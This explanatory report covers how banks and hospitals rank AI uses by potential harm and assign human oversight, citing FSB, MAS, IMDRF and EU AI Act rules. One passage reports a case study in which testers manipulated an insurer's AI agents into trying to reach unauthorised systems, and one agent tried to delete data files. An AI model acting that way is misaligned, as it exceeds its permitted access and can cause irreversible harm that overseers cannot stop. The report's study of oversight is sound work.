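# Human oversight of AI in finance and healthcare: ranking uses by potential harm and intervening in real time

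## What does it mean to match human oversight to potential harm, and why do finance and healthcare stand out?

Human oversight of artificial intelligence (AI) is the work people do to check, correct or stop what an AI system produces. To match oversight to potential harm, a bank or hospital ranks its uses of AI by the damage an error could do. It checks the software lightly where mistakes would do little harm, and involves people more closely in decisions that could ruin or injure someone. Regulators increasingly ask for this. The Financial Stability Board, which coordinates the work of national financial authorities, published 12 voluntary practices for AI on 15 October 2026. One of them, according to DIGIT's *12 Steps to Safer AI Adoption in Financial Services* (2026), is for firms to have people supervise each application in proportion to its risks, complexity and autonomy.

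### What makes one error worse than another

Suppose a bank's software charges a customer's card twice for the same purchase. The customer notices and disputes the charge, and the bank has an established procedure for getting the money back. Now suppose the software sends the same sum by instant transfer to the wrong account. The money arrives within seconds, the recipient can withdraw it or transfer it elsewhere, and the bank may have to ask the recipient to return it.

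The same contrast exists in hospitals. If a system drafts an appointment letter badly, the patient calls and a clerk sends a better one. If a system drafts a prescription for ten times the right dose and a nurse gives the drug, no one can take it back out. There may be an antidote, or the patient may tolerate the dose, but neither is guaranteed.

Impact is how much damage an error does if nobody stops it, and likelihood is how often such an error happens. The two bank errors could involve the same sum and be equally likely, yet still call for different oversight because they differ in irreversibility. An error is irreversible if nobody can fully undo or compensate for its harm once it has taken effect. The last property is the time between the error and its final harm. There is a day to catch a wrong dose on a prescription that the pharmacy will fill tomorrow, but there may be only minutes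 if someone types the same dose into a running infusion pump.

Whether a financial error is reversible can depend on who bears the loss. If a bank refunds a misdirected transfer from its own funds, the error is reversed for the customer but not for the bank. No one can restore a patient's damaged kidney in this way, which is one reason to be careful about applying a scale of harm from finance to medicine.

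The order of the four examples can also change with the circumstances. A double charge can empty the account of someone whose rent is due the next morning, and an appointment letter with the wrong date can delay a cancer diagnosis, while many wrong doses do no lasting damage. The ranking should therefore consider each particular use and the people it affects.

Organisations that do this ranking sort their AI uses into impact tiers by how much harm an error could do, and each tier has its own controls. Financial firms also assess materiality, which is how important a use is to the firm's survival, critical operations and legal duties. A chatbot that few customers use may be immaterial to a large bank but still risky, because it could give one of them ruinous advice. Inherent risk is the risk of a use before any controls, and residual risk is what remains after them. Drafting prescriptions,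 for example, carries a high inherent risk. Having a pharmacist check each draft can lower the residual risk, but how much depends largely on how reliable the checks are.

### What generative models and agents change

Banks and hospitals used AI long before generative models, and much of that older AI is predictive. A credit-scoring model takes facts about an applicant and returns a number. An image classifier takes a photograph of a retina and returns a label, such as "signs of diabetic eye disease". An overseer of either system has a small set of possible outputs to check, and the lender and the clinic can count the errors once they learn which borrowers defaulted and which patients were ill. Kandikatla and Radeljić (2025), in *AI and Human Oversight*, still recommend that a doctor weigh the retinal finding against the patient's own account and a physical examination, to avoid false positives.

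A generative model produces new text, images or other content, usually in reply to a prompt. The most familiar kind is the large language model, which works with text. Its output is open-ended, so nobody can list in advance all the ways a discharge summary might go wrong. It can also produce hallucinations, which the glossary in the June 2026 consultation draft of the Financial Stability Board's *Sound Practices for Responsible Adoption of Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026) defines as seemingly confident but inaccurate outputs, or nonsensical fabrications. Because its errors are fluent, an invented allergy in a patient's notes can read as smoothly as a real one. This increases the danger of automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output even when other evidence shows it is wrong.

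Many generative AI systems also choose each next fragment of text partly at random, so the same question asked twice can produce different wording and sometimes a different answer. A good test result last month is therefore weaker evidence that the system works well today than it would be for a fixed scoring formula. The Financial Stability Board suggests that people periodically spot-check generative outputs to confirm that they stay consistent.

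An AI agent is a system built on a generative model that plans and carries out actions through other software, such as sending a payment. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (Darapaneni, Padmaja K and Gnana Chaithra D, 2026) separates prediction, recommendation, decision and execution, as its own working vocabulary rather than an established taxonomy. A model can predict that a payment is fraudulent, recommend blocking it, decide to block it, or block it. If it only predicts or recommends, a person can still catch an error before it affects the customer. An agent can carry out all four steps, so human review has to be added deliberately.

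DIGIT describes a case study from the Board's final report in which a large life insurer found that testers could manipulate its agents into trying to reach systems they had no permission to use. One agent tried to delete data files. The Board had warned in June that staff might be unaware of an agent's actions or unable to intervene quickly, and that the risks of autonomous AI can "materialise at great speed" (quoted in The Standard's *Global watchdog calls for tighter controls on agentic AI in finance*). Long runs make intervention harder because a supervisor who checks only at the end sees the result after the agent has acted. The Asian Banker's *Financial Stability Board points banks towards AI monitoring AI* reports that JPMorgan's chief analytics officer, Derek Waldron, described plans to deploy agents during 2026 that could work for hours on their own, but said security concerns still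 ruled out longer-running ones.

### The forms oversight can take

The Board's June draft lists six common forms of human oversight but does not present the list as complete. A firm can apply several forms to one system.

| Form | What it involves | The Board's example |
|---|---|---|
| Human-in-the-loop | A person approves each decision before it takes effect | Approving a health insurance claim |
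| AI-in-the-loop | AI helps people with the monitoring, and people keep control | Staff respond to automated alerts |
| Human-on-the-loop | The system acts by itself while a person monitors it and steps in when needed | A chatbot handles routine enquiries, and a member of staff takes over when it detects frustration |
| Human-in-command | People set the system's scope, limits and degree of autonomy without reviewing single decisions | Setting guardrails for an AI agent |
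| Kill switch | A person halts or restricts a running system at once | Disabling algorithmic trading |
| Contestability | The person affected can appeal to a human and seek redress | A customer appeals against an AI-enabled loan refusal |

The chatbot example also illustrates escalation, which means passing a case from the automated system to a person under a set rule. An approval gate is a point where a system must stop until a person allows the next step. Human-in-the-loop oversight puts a gate before every decision, but a firm can instead place gates only at the dangerous steps of an agent's work. The Board moved in that direction in its final guidance. It wants firms to set clear, risk-based triggers for when an agent must seek human approval, according to The Express Tribune's *Global financial watchdog calls for more human oversight of agentic AI* (2026).

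Writers do not use these labels consistently, so a hospital that reports having "humans in command" has not made clear whether a doctor looks at each recommendation. Kandikatla and Radeljić give an example of human-in-command in which an AI system predicts safety risks in a clinical trial and a researcher approves, changes or rejects its recommendations. Under the Board's definitions, this looks like human-in-the-loop, because a person judges individual outputs. The Board's usage is easier to work with because it distinguishes the person who sets the limits from the person who reviews the case.

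The label "human in the loop" also doesn't establish whether the person can intervene. In a September 2026 report on AI regulation, the UK Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights wrote that the "mere presence" of a human in the loop does not amount to meaningful involvement. Crick (2026) quotes the committee in *Human rights in the loop* and adds an engineering condition that the reviewer must have real permission, and practical power, to act on an independent judgement within the time available. Crick is a scientific adviser to the UK government but wrote in a personal capacity. The Financial Stability Board likewise asks that overseers have enough ability, authority and incentive to intervene, and contrasts this with box-ticking.

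That power depends partly on how someone else built the system. EU law distinguishes the provider, which develops an AI system or puts it on the market, from the deployer, which uses it in its work. A hospital is often a deployer and may be unable to add a pause button that the provider left out. The Board therefore advises financial firms to find out, before they buy a product, how far its design allows effective oversight.

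### Oversight before the harm is final

Regulators have no single definition of "real-time" oversight. A workable one is oversight that can change the outcome before the harm becomes final. On this definition speed has no fixed value. What counts is the window between the error and the point of no return, and three things have to fit inside it:

time to notice + time to judge + time for the intervention to take effect < time until the harm is final

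Say a bank holds unusual payments for ten minutes before releasing them. An alert appears after one minute, waits six minutes in a reviewer's queue, and takes two minutes to judge. The reviewer can cancel the payment with a minute to spare. Put one more two-minute case ahead of it in the queue and the money has gone, although the reviewer is just as skilled and the alert was just as accurate. (The numbers are invented, but the arithmetic is general.)

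The time available to intervene varies widely between uses. A trading algorithm can place an order within milliseconds, too fast for anyone to approve it, so people have to set limits beforehand and software has to enforce them. A person with a kill switch can still stop later orders, but not those that have already gone through. The window for stopping a payment may be minutes if the bank holds the payment, or seconds if it doesn't. For a loan refusal, the window may be days, because the applicant can appeal and the house may still be for sale when the answer comes. Contestability, though slow, would then count as real-time oversight. A complaints procedure comes too late to prevent harm from a wrong drug dose.

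Organisations can often choose how much time people have to intervene. They can extend it by holding large transfers or by keeping a prescription as a draft until a pharmacist signs it. Approval gates like these prevent a harmful action from starting before someone has reviewed it, so the reviewer doesn't have to act faster than the system. Under human-on-the-loop oversight, the reviewer does face that time pressure because the system is already acting.

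However, Kandikatla and Radeljić point out that human review can delay decisions in medical emergencies and other urgent situations. If a system flags a likely stroke and the scan then sits in a queue for approval, the approval step itself causes harm. In such cases, stopping to ask a human is not obviously the safer choice, and somebody has to decide in advance whether waiting is worse than acting without review.

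### Why these two sectors, and why the sector does not settle the tier

Kandikatla and Radeljić single out healthcare because it directly affects patient safety, and finance because it involves personal wealth, market stability and fraud. They warn that poor oversight or undetected model errors can cause serious and possibly irreversible harm. But they make similar points about transport, where failures kill people, and about manufacturing and education, so severity alone doesn't explain why finance and healthcare are such good places to study oversight.

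A better explanation may be that both sectors handle trivial and irreversible tasks side by side. One payments department handles both disputable card charges and instant transfers, and one hospital ward both writes letters and sets drug doses. The same language model could plausibly draft the text for all of these tasks. Both sectors also make decisions on short deadlines, so whether a person can act in time is a daily question.

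Published examples assign different levels of oversight to uses within the same sector. The Financial Stability Board puts the health insurance claim under human-in-the-loop and the routine customer enquiry under human-on-the-loop, and one insurer could run both. In clinical trials, Kandikatla and Radeljić want a researcher to review the AI's choice of participants, but would let software process most reports of non-serious side effects by itself and flag the ones it cannot handle. Many errors in banks and hospitals are reversible, and a rule that treated every use in either sector as high-impact would take up reviewers' time with appointment letters and leave them less time to check doses.

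## How is potential harm scored, and how does the score decide the level of oversight?

If a use's sector doesn't determine its oversight tier, someone has to score the use. Most published schemes combine how bad a wrong output could be with how much the decision depends on that output. They differ on whether to include likelihood, and few separately weigh whether the harm can be undone.

### The patient's condition and the role of the output

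The International Medical Device Regulators Forum (IMDRF), a voluntary group of regulators from around the world, published such a scheme in 2014, years before large language models reached hospitals. *Software as a Medical Device* covers software that serves a medical purpose without being part of a physical device.

The manufacturer first states what the software is for and uses that statement to identify the role of its output. The software may treat or diagnose, leading to immediate or near-term action; drive clinical management, by guiding the next test or treatment; or only inform a clinician. The manufacturer then judges whether the patient's condition is critical, serious or non-serious. The role and the condition together determine the category, from I (lowest impact) to IV (highest).

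| Role of the output | Critical condition | Serious condition | Non-serious condition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treats or diagnoses | IV | III | II |
| Guides the next test or treatment | III | II | I |
| Only informs a clinician | II | I | I |

Software that reads brain scans in acute stroke, where treatment depends on telling a clot from a bleed, is in category IV. Radiotherapy planning software is in category III, an insulin dose calculator is in II, and software that stores past blood pressure readings is in I. None of these examples is a generative model, but IMDRF applies the same categories to any technology, so a language model with the same purpose would get the same category. Software with several purposes gets the highest category that applies to any of them. A chatbot whose maker offers it for diagnosing every condition would therefore be in category IV, even if most of its users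 had minor illnesses.

The scheme accounts for time through the patient's condition. IMDRF notes that urgency in a critical case can affect the user's ability to reflect on the output, while conditions that progress more slowly give the user a chance to spot a wrong recommendation.

IMDRF offered its 2014 framework as a common vocabulary and said it was not a regulatory classification, so regulators and hospitals still have to decide which oversight controls go with each category. IMDRF (2025), guidance on software-specific risk, builds on that framework and includes examples that link software features to risks.

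### Importance to the firm and danger to others

In its June 2026 draft, the Financial Stability Board treated materiality and risk as separate concepts. A financial firm may assess both in one process, and both affect how much human oversight a use of AI gets.

A firm judges materiality by how critical the business line is and how much that line depends on the AI, which might only sort documents or might be essential. It judges risk by what the AI could do wrong. The Board's list of risk factors includes autonomy, access to systems and sensitive data, scope of action, reliability and the feasibility of human oversight. A use that nobody can supervise properly is riskier for that reason, so the feasibility of oversight affects the score, and the score then helps decide the level of oversight.

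An agent that files meeting notes has low materiality, but the Board points out that it may still have access to IT systems or a large amount of sensitive data, and could do serious harm if it acted outside its limits. A firm that scored only the importance of the task would miss this risk and give the agent the lightest checks. The risk is instead assessed both before and after controls are applied. Removing the agent's access to customer files lowers the residual risk without anyone reviewing the notes, and is probably cheaper than hiring a reviewer.

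Scores also go out of date. Firms often try AI in non-critical work and extend it to critical operations as they gain confidence, so the Board wants them to reassess periodically and after events such as an incident or a decision to scale up.

The Monetary Authority of Singapore (MAS), the country's central bank and financial regulator, set out a shorter list in draft guidelines in November 2025. Firms would have to assess at least impact, complexity and reliance, according to *Singapore*, a summary by the law firm Baker McKenzie. Waystone's *WCS Consultation MAS Guidelines on Artificial Intelligence Risk Management* (2026) describes impact as the effect on customers, operations and compliance. Complexity covers opaque models and data problems, and reliance concerns mission-critical decisions and customer outcomes. Each firm would set its own assessment method, apply it before and after controls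 are in place, and match its controls to the result. The MAS announcement, republished by Mondo Visione, includes human oversight among those controls.

The complexity criterion matters most for generative models. Suppose an insurer replaces a fixed scoring formula with a large language model and uses it for the same claims in the same way. Impact and reliance stay the same, but complexity rises because staff can no longer trace how an input led to an output.

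MAS issued the final guidelines on 7 October 2026, and they take effect a year later. Xinhua's *Singapore issues AI risk-management guidelines for financial institutions* (2026) describes them as covering all AI technologies and applying in proportion to risk. It does not list the three criteria, so it is safer to attribute those to the draft. MAS plans to consult the industry in 2027 on what further guidance AI agents need (Tan, 2026, *MAS rolls out AI risk management guidelines for Singapore’s financial sector*).

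### From a score to a reviewer

Kandikatla and Radeljić go further and assign a form of oversight to each score. They adapt their matrix from a 2018 engineering standard for computer models used with medical devices. One axis is model influence, the weight of the AI's output relative to other evidence. The other is decision consequence, which combines the severity of the harm, its probability and the chance of detecting the error before it does damage.

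A use that is high on both axes is high-risk and gets what they call human-in-command oversight. Medium and medium-high risks get human-in-the-loop, and lower ones get human-on-the-loop. (They also describe human-on-the-loop as suitable for "low- to medium-risk" uses, so a plain "medium" could go either way.)

Their finance case is a predictive, not generative, model that recommends whether to approve a bank loan. They rate both influence and consequence as high because the output directly affects access to credit, and a mistake can cause losses, penalties and breaches of fair-lending rules. A loan officer makes the final decision and can consider circumstances such as a recent job change. Their healthcare case is automated appointment scheduling, which they rate as medium influence and low consequence, so the risk is low-medium. The system runs by itself, and staff step in when something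 looks wrong.

The loan example's score puts it under "human-in-command", but elsewhere the paper puts credit approval under "human-in-the-loop". This makes little practical difference because an officer decides either way. But if a bank used the Financial Stability Board's definition of "human-in-command", the highest harm score would lead to the least oversight of each loan.

The scheduling score also depends on the assumption that a booking error is unlikely to harm anyone, which is reasonable for routine check-ups but much less so for urgent cancer referrals. Kandikatla and Radeljić offer the cases as illustrations and chose the ratings themselves, so the cases don't show that the resulting oversight works. They don't score reversibility either, so a disputable card payment and an instant transfer of the same size could end up in the same cell.

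### Reversibility as a trigger of its own

Kang (2026), in *Governed AI-Assisted Engineering*, does score it. Kang's rule is for AI agents that write software at banks and other regulated firms. In Tier 1, a person approves the agent's approach before it writes any code and approves the result before release. In Tier 2, the agent writes and tests the code alone and a person approves the release. In Tier 3, the code goes live automatically, with monitoring afterwards. A firm works through these steps in order and stops at the first that applies:

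1. Code for a function where the regulator requires human oversight, such as credit approval, goes to Tier 1.
2. Code that affects customers directly goes to Tier 2.
3. Code that affects customers indirectly goes to Tier 2 if it involves personal data or if nobody can roll it back without harming customers.
4. If the classification is too uncertain, the code goes to Tier 1.
5. Code with a direct link to a function from step 1 goes to Tier 1, and code with a more distant link goes to Tier 2.
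6. Everything else goes to Tier 3.

Irreversibility alone can therefore trigger human review, but only at step 3. It can't move customer-facing code up to Tier 1. It also has no effect on purely internal code, so a script that permanently deletes an internal archive could go live without human approval.

The order of the steps can also lower oversight when risk rises. Internal code with a direct link to credit approval gets Tier 1 at step 5. If the same code also affected customers directly, the process would stop at step 2 and assign Tier 2, which requires less oversight. This is a counterexample to Kang's theorem that raising a risk dimension never lowers the level of oversight. Customer-facing code also never reaches the check for uncertain cases at step 4. Moving steps 4 and 5 ahead of step 2 would fix both problems.

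Kang has not tested the rule in production, and a planned review by five to eight practitioners was still to come. The estimate that firms would keep 84–97% of their agents' coding speed is a weighted average of assumed workloads and speeds. None of Kang's six example tasks tests the reversibility trigger, because step 1 already puts the only irreversible one, changing a credit approval threshold, in Tier 1.

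### When a check before the action pays for itself

Reversibility should lower the estimated harm of an action in proportion to the share of the loss that someone can recover later. If p is the chance that an action is wrong, L is the loss if it is, and r is the recoverable share, then the average loss per action without a check is p × L × (1 − r).

Now add a reviewer who catches a share d of the errors, at a cost c per action for the reviewer's time and the delay. Only the missed errors get through, so the average cost becomes p × (1 − d) × L × (1 − r) + c. Review before action is the cheaper option when

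p × d × L × (1 − r) > c

Suppose a bank's agent prepares payments of £8,000, gets 0.5% of them wrong, and passes them to a reviewer who catches 80% of the errors at a cost of £6 each. (All the numbers are invented.)

| | Card payment | Instant transfer |
|---|---|---|
| Share recoverable later (r) | 0.95 | 0.2 |
| Average loss that review prevents | £1.60 | £25.60 |
| Cost of review (c) | £6 | £6 |
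| Decision | Release | Hold for review |
| Payment size above which review pays | £30,000 | £1,875 |

The payments differ only in r, which is enough to reverse the decision. The last row is relevant to a control in the Financial Stability Board's draft, which suggests human approval or dual authorisation for agents' transactions above a certain value. A single limit of £5,000 would hold both payments for review, and the bank would lose money by reviewing the card payment. It would do better with a separate limit for each type of payment.

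The result also depends on how many errors the reviewer catches. If the reviewer catches fewer than about 19% of them, even the instant transfer isn't worth holding for review. c also has to include the harm caused by waiting and the cost of wrongly stopping correct payments. For a suspected stroke, the harm caused by waiting could outweigh everything else in the formula.

The test uses an average error rate for a whole class of actions, although a bank may be able to identify the doubtful ones. Because it also averages losses, it treats one loss of £8,000 the same as 8,000 losses of £1. The larger loss could leave a customer unable to pay the rent, so L should include the consequences of a loss as well as the missing money.

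### Why medicine often puts severity first

The same test can favour skipping review even when an error would be fatal, if such errors are rare enough, which is an uncomfortable result. Suppose a death counts as a £2 million loss, a figure chosen only for the arithmetic, with nothing recoverable and the same reviewer as before. If one drafted prescription in 100,000 contains a fatal error, review prevents an average loss of £16 per prescription, which is £6 more than it costs. If the rate is one in a million, review prevents an average loss of only £1.60, which is less than it costs, so under the test the drafts would go through unchecked.

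A manufacturer using the IMDRF matrix can't justify a lower category by arguing that harm is unlikely, because the category doesn't depend on likelihood. IMDRF does list the user's ability to detect a wrong output and the strength of the clinical evidence among the factors that affect patient safety, but it expects manufacturers to address them through safeguards in design and use, not by lowering the category.

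One reason to prefer this approach is that any price for a death is open to dispute, and the whole calculation depends on it. Another is that very low error rates are hard to establish. If a system makes no fatal errors in 300 test cases, the true rate could still be as high as 1%, at the usual 95% confidence level. This upper limit is roughly three divided by the number of cases tested without a fatal error, so showing a rate below one in a million would take about three million such cases. Few hospitals could collect that many before relying on a language model, and they might have to repeat the testing after an update to the model.

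Potential harm also depends on scale. If one prescription per million contains a fatal error, a health service that issues hundreds of millions of prescriptions would expect hundreds of such errors, even though the rate sounds negligible in a single clinic.

Ranking by severity can commit scarce reviewers to errors that almost never happen. IMDRF's matrix partly limits this by also considering the role of the output, so software that only informs a clinician stays in category II even when the patient's condition is critical. Kandikatla and Radeljić, by contrast, count probability in healthcare. The case for leaving probability out is strongest for a new system with a short record and weakens as good evidence builds up.

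### What risk matrices get wrong

Most of these schemes sort uses into categories, which can mislead. In *What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?* (2008), the risk analyst Louis Anthony Cox studied matrices that combine frequency with severity. He found that a typical matrix could correctly and unambiguously compare only a small fraction of randomly chosen pairs of hazards, perhaps fewer than 10%, and could give the higher rating to the smaller risk.

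Suppose, for example, that a bank calls an error "rare" if it happens less than 1% of the time and a loss "major" if it exceeds £10,000. One use goes wrong 0.9% of the time and loses £9,000 each time, so it is rare and minor and gets the lowest rating. Another goes wrong 0.01% of the time and loses £12,000 each time, so it is rare but major and gets a higher rating. Yet the average loss is £81 for the lower-rated use and £1.20 for the higher-rated one.

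Cox found that risk matrices perform worst when frequent hazards are mild and severe ones are rare, and that they can then do worse than choosing at random. This is a concern for banks and hospitals because many of their AI uses broadly fit that pattern. For example, clumsy letters are much more common than fatal doses.

The example above doesn't apply directly to IMDRF's matrix, which has no frequency axis. But Cox also objected that matrices put very different risks in the same box and that people may disagree about which box is right, and IMDRF's own examples show both problems. Sound therapy for tinnitus and radiotherapy planning are both in category III. The insulin calculator is in category II, as an aid in a serious condition, but IMDRF also says that software for lay users in a serious condition, without professional support, should be treated as if the condition were critical. That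 rule would move the calculator to III if patients used it on their own.

Some researchers accept Cox's mathematics and propose better matrices. E. S. Levine argued in 2012 for logarithmic scales, on which each step multiplies the frequency or the loss by a fixed factor, such as ten. Adding the steps on the two axes then approximates multiplying frequency by loss, which makes reversals like the one above less severe. Nijs Jan Duijm suggested in 2015 that analysts could plot risks on continuous scales instead of sorting them into boxes.

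A matrix can still be useful when an organisation lacks the true frequencies and losses that Cox's comparisons assume are available, which is often why it uses a matrix. For a hospital with 40 proposed uses of a language model and no error data, a rough sort may be better than an unrecorded hunch. Cox concluded that people should use matrices with caution and explain the judgements inside them, rather than abandon them. That seems right for AI, where a matrix can help decide which uses to examine first. For payments, where a bank can measure errors and losses, the calculation is better.

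### When firms score their own uses

In all of these schemes, someone inside the organisation does the scoring, and a high score costs that organisation money. In IMDRF's scheme, the manufacturer's statement of purpose determines the category. Software that diagnoses whether a skin lesion is malignant is in category IV, but software that supplements the other information a clinician uses for the same diagnosis is in category III. A manufacturer could move down a category by describing the product as an aid, even if busy clinicians treated its output as the diagnosis.

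The review test is open to the same pressure, even if the bank falsifies nothing, because the bank pays for the reviewer while the customer may bear much of the loss. Suppose the customer bears 90% of the loss on the £8,000 instant transfer. A bank that counted only its own £800 would find that review prevents £2.56 of loss, less than the £6 it costs, and would release the payment. When everyone's losses are counted, review prevents £25.60, so the payment should wait.

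Separating the people who score a use from those who profit from it should help. The Financial Stability Board's draft has firms assign monitoring after launch to staff who did not design the system, and the same principle could apply to the original score. Kang lets a task move up a tier immediately but requires approval from compliance staff and at least 20 clean releases in a row before it moves down. That is a small sample, because by the reasoning used for fatal errors, 20 clean releases are still consistent with a failure rate of about 14%.

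Regulators can also limit a firm's discretion. MAS holds financial firms accountable for AI that third parties develop or run for them, according to CNA's *Financial institutions remain accountable for third-party AI under new MAS guidelines* (2026), so a bank can't avoid a high score by buying the system from someone else. EU law goes further by listing categories of high-risk use.

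## What does EU law require of human overseers?

The AI Act, the EU's main law on artificial intelligence, entered into force in 2024 and lists high-risk uses. Providers must design systems for these uses so that people can oversee them, and deployers must appoint people to do so. AI is also high-risk if it is a regulated product, or a safety component of one, that needs an outside assessment under product law before sale.

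The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) explain both routes with examples. The guidelines are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act with final authority. The Commission has promised a final version by the end of 2026, according to Secure Privacy's *EU AI Act high-risk classification 2026* (2026).

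### Which financial and medical uses are high-risk

| Use of AI | High-risk under the Commission's draft? |
|---|---|
| Assessing whether a person can repay a mortgage or consumer loan | Yes |
| Detecting fraud in credit applications | No, if that is the main purpose |
| Assessing risk or setting premiums for life or health insurance | Yes |
| Handling health insurance claims | No |
| Deciding who is eligible for public healthcare | Yes |
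| Ranking emergency patients, or classifying emergency calls, by urgency | Yes |
| Scheduling medical appointments | No |

The EU's list of high-risk uses is based on what a system is for and does not directly account for whether its errors can be reversed. An AI agent that only sends payments isn't on the list, although an instant transfer can be very hard to recover. The Financial Stability Board used approval of a health insurance claim as its example of human-in-the-loop oversight, but the Commission does not class claims handling as high-risk. A firm that reserved human review for uses on the EU list would therefore leave some serious errors unchecked.

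EU law also treats fraud detection unevenly. In lending, it is exempt from the high-risk category, even if its output later feeds into the credit assessment. Life and health insurance have no such exemption, so a pricing system stays high-risk even if it also looks for fraud. A public authority's system that flags suspicious claims for sickness benefit is high-risk too, because a flag can delay or stop the payment. But a false fraud alert can also stop a mortgage, so harm to the applicant doesn't explain the difference.

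AI in a medical device is generally high-risk if product law requires an independent assessment of the device. MedDeviceGuide's *EU AI Act high-risk classification guidelines* lists the classes that need one: IIa, IIb and III for most devices, and B, C and D for in vitro tests, which examine samples such as blood. Manufacturers certify many class I devices themselves, and AI in those is generally not high-risk. AI that only makes a device more convenient or efficient is also generally not high-risk, unless its failure would endanger someone. An emergency triage system that isn't a medical device is still high-risk because the AI Act lists emergency triage as a high-risk use.

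### The exemption for preparatory tasks

A system for a listed use can still be exempt if it doesn't materially influence the decision. The Act has four grounds for exemption, and the most relevant to language models covers systems that only do preparatory work, such as searching or translating documents. The European Commission gives the example of two chatbots for officials who decide on care or healthcare benefits. One looks up facts such as the applicant's age and is exempt. The other answers legal questions about the applicant's eligibility and is high-risk, even though the official makes the final decision.

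Providers can't take a system out of the high-risk class only by adding a human approval step. Systems that profile people, which means automatically evaluating personal aspects such as their finances or health, can't be exempted from the class. This excludes most credit scoring from the exemption. Providers also can't avoid the class by splitting an AI agent into parts that look harmless, because the Commission would assess the linked parts together.

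In one of the draft's examples, a system that summarises medical reports for a benefits official is exempt, partly because the official must review the relevant information in the reports. This reasoning looks weak. An official who reads the reports in full gains little from the summary, while one who relies on the summary may miss a diagnosis that it left out. The exemption also removes the legal safeguards that would help if the official stopped reading the reports carefully.

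### How a general-purpose model becomes high-risk

A large language model has no single purpose, so its risk class depends on how the provider presents it and what customers do with it. If the provider markets it as suitable for almost anything and doesn't consistently exclude high-risk uses, the European Commission would treat those uses as intended, especially where they are feasible and foreseeable. Banning credit scoring in the terms of service wouldn't keep the model out of the high-risk class if the sales material showed a bank using it to assess borrowers.

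If a provider excludes credit scoring as a use of its model but a bank adapts the model to assess borrowers, the bank has changed the model's intended purpose. The bank therefore takes on the provider's legal duties, including the duty to design for human oversight.

The original provider would normally have to help by providing documentation, known failure modes and technical access. But under an amendment in the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, this duty doesn't apply if the provider clearly specified that nobody should turn its system into a high-risk one. The bank could then be responsible for overseeing a model without anyone having to tell it about the model's known weaknesses.

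### Article 14, clause by clause

The requirements for oversight are in Article 14 of the Act. The European Commission's *Article 14* page incorporates the 2026 amendments to the Act, which left this article unchanged.

Paragraph 1 requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively during use. Under paragraph 2, oversight must aim to prevent or minimise risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, including risks from reasonably foreseeable misuse. Paragraph 3 requires oversight measures to be proportionate to the system's risks, autonomy and context. The provider can build these measures into the system, specify them for the deployer to carry out, or do both.

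Paragraph 4 sets out what the overseer must be able to do, "as appropriate and proportionate". Take a language model that ranks patients in an emergency department by urgency, with a nurse as the overseer. The nurse must be able to:

- (a) understand what the model can and cannot do, and monitor it well enough to notice anomalies, such as poor rankings for patients who speak through an interpreter;
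- (b) remain aware of automation bias;
- (c) interpret the output correctly, for example by knowing whether "urgency 0.7" is a probability or a point on a scale;
- (d) decide not to use the model, or disregard, override or reverse its output, for example by moving a patient to the front of the queue;
- (e) intervene, or stop the model with a button or similar procedure that brings it to a safe state.

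Clause (b) requires only awareness of automation bias. A nurse may know about the bias and still follow a wrong ranking, and whether warnings reduce it is a question for experiments. Clause (d) covers reversing an output, but not undoing its effects. If the nurse corrects the ranking after an hour, the wait may already have harmed a patient with sepsis.

The "safe state" in clause (e) takes some planning. If the nurse stops the model, staff must still have the patient list and be able to triage by hand. Stopping an agent safely halfway through a task is harder, because it may have cancelled one appointment without booking the replacement.

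Article 14 sets no time limit for overseers to respond. Suppose a model puts an emergency call at the back of the queue and a supervisor checks the queue every 15 minutes. The supervisor can override the model, but may do so too late. A regulator could argue that such checks are out of proportion to the risk, but could not cite a legal time limit. A single limit would be hard to write because the time available varies widely between uses. However, the Act could have required providers to state how much time an overseer has to intervene.

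There is also no rule that a person must approve every output. Human-on-the-loop oversight can therefore comply if it is proportionate to the risk.

Article 14 requires two competent people to separately confirm an AI system's result only for remote biometric identification, such as picking out a face in a crowd. They must confirm the match before the deployer acts on it, with exceptions for policing, migration, border control and asylum. The requirement does not apply to refusing a mortgage or setting a drug dose.

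### What the bank or hospital must do

The European Commission's *Article 26* page sets out separate duties for deployers, who must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and support them in the work. The Act leaves each deployer free to organise its own staff. IAPP's *EU AI Act deployer evidence gaps SMEs will miss*, from an association of privacy professionals, warns that teams often point to an organisational chart and assume that is enough. Even if a chart establishes who is responsible, it can't establish that this person has time to read the outputs.

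A deployer must also follow the provider's instructions and monitor the system. A deployer that has reason to believe that using the system as instructed could present a risk to health, safety or fundamental rights must suspend use and tell the provider or distributor and the regulator without undue delay. After a serious incident, it must inform the provider immediately, then the regulator. It must tell people when a listed high-risk system makes or helps make decisions about them.

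Deployers must keep the system's automatic logs for at least six months, unless another law sets a different period. Six months may be too short for investigating a missed cancer, which can take years to discover.

The Act treats banks and insurers as having fulfilled their monitoring duty if they comply with the internal governance rules in EU financial law. They must still appoint competent overseers.

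### When the rules apply, and what is still missing

Most of these duties are not yet in force. In July 2026 the European Union postponed them, mainly because technical standards and national authorities weren't ready. The start date moved from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for listed uses, and from 2 August 2027 to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products.

Older systems may be exempt for longer. If a bank starts using a credit-scoring system in November 2027, the high-risk rules will apply to it only if its design later changes significantly. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if their design doesn't change. Replacing the language model inside a system might count as a significant change, which would make it difficult to keep a generative product up to date without losing the exemption.

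The missing standards matter because Article 14 is so general. A harmonised standard turns a legal requirement into technical specifications, and a provider that follows it is presumed to comply with the law. On 27 November 2026, the EU's ombudswoman, Teresa Anjinho, called for more openness in how the AI standards are written (European Ombudsman, *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI*, 2026). The Commission must also still issue separate guidelines on the requirements, including Articles 14 and 26, because the May 2026 draft covers only classification.

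The Omnibus kept the AI Act directly applicable to medical devices but allowed its overlap with device law to be reduced. By 2 August 2027, the Commission must specify where product rules already give equivalent protection, so that they can replace some of the AI Act's requirements. (This date is from the official text; Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) gives the deadline as 2028.) The Commission could limit Article 14 in this way but not Article 26. A hospital would therefore still have to appoint competent overseers, even if device law governed how the manufacturer designs the device for human oversight.

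### When a score is already a decision

Since 2018, Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) has given people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. Automatically refusing an online credit application is a standard example. The Omnibus leaves this rule unchanged.

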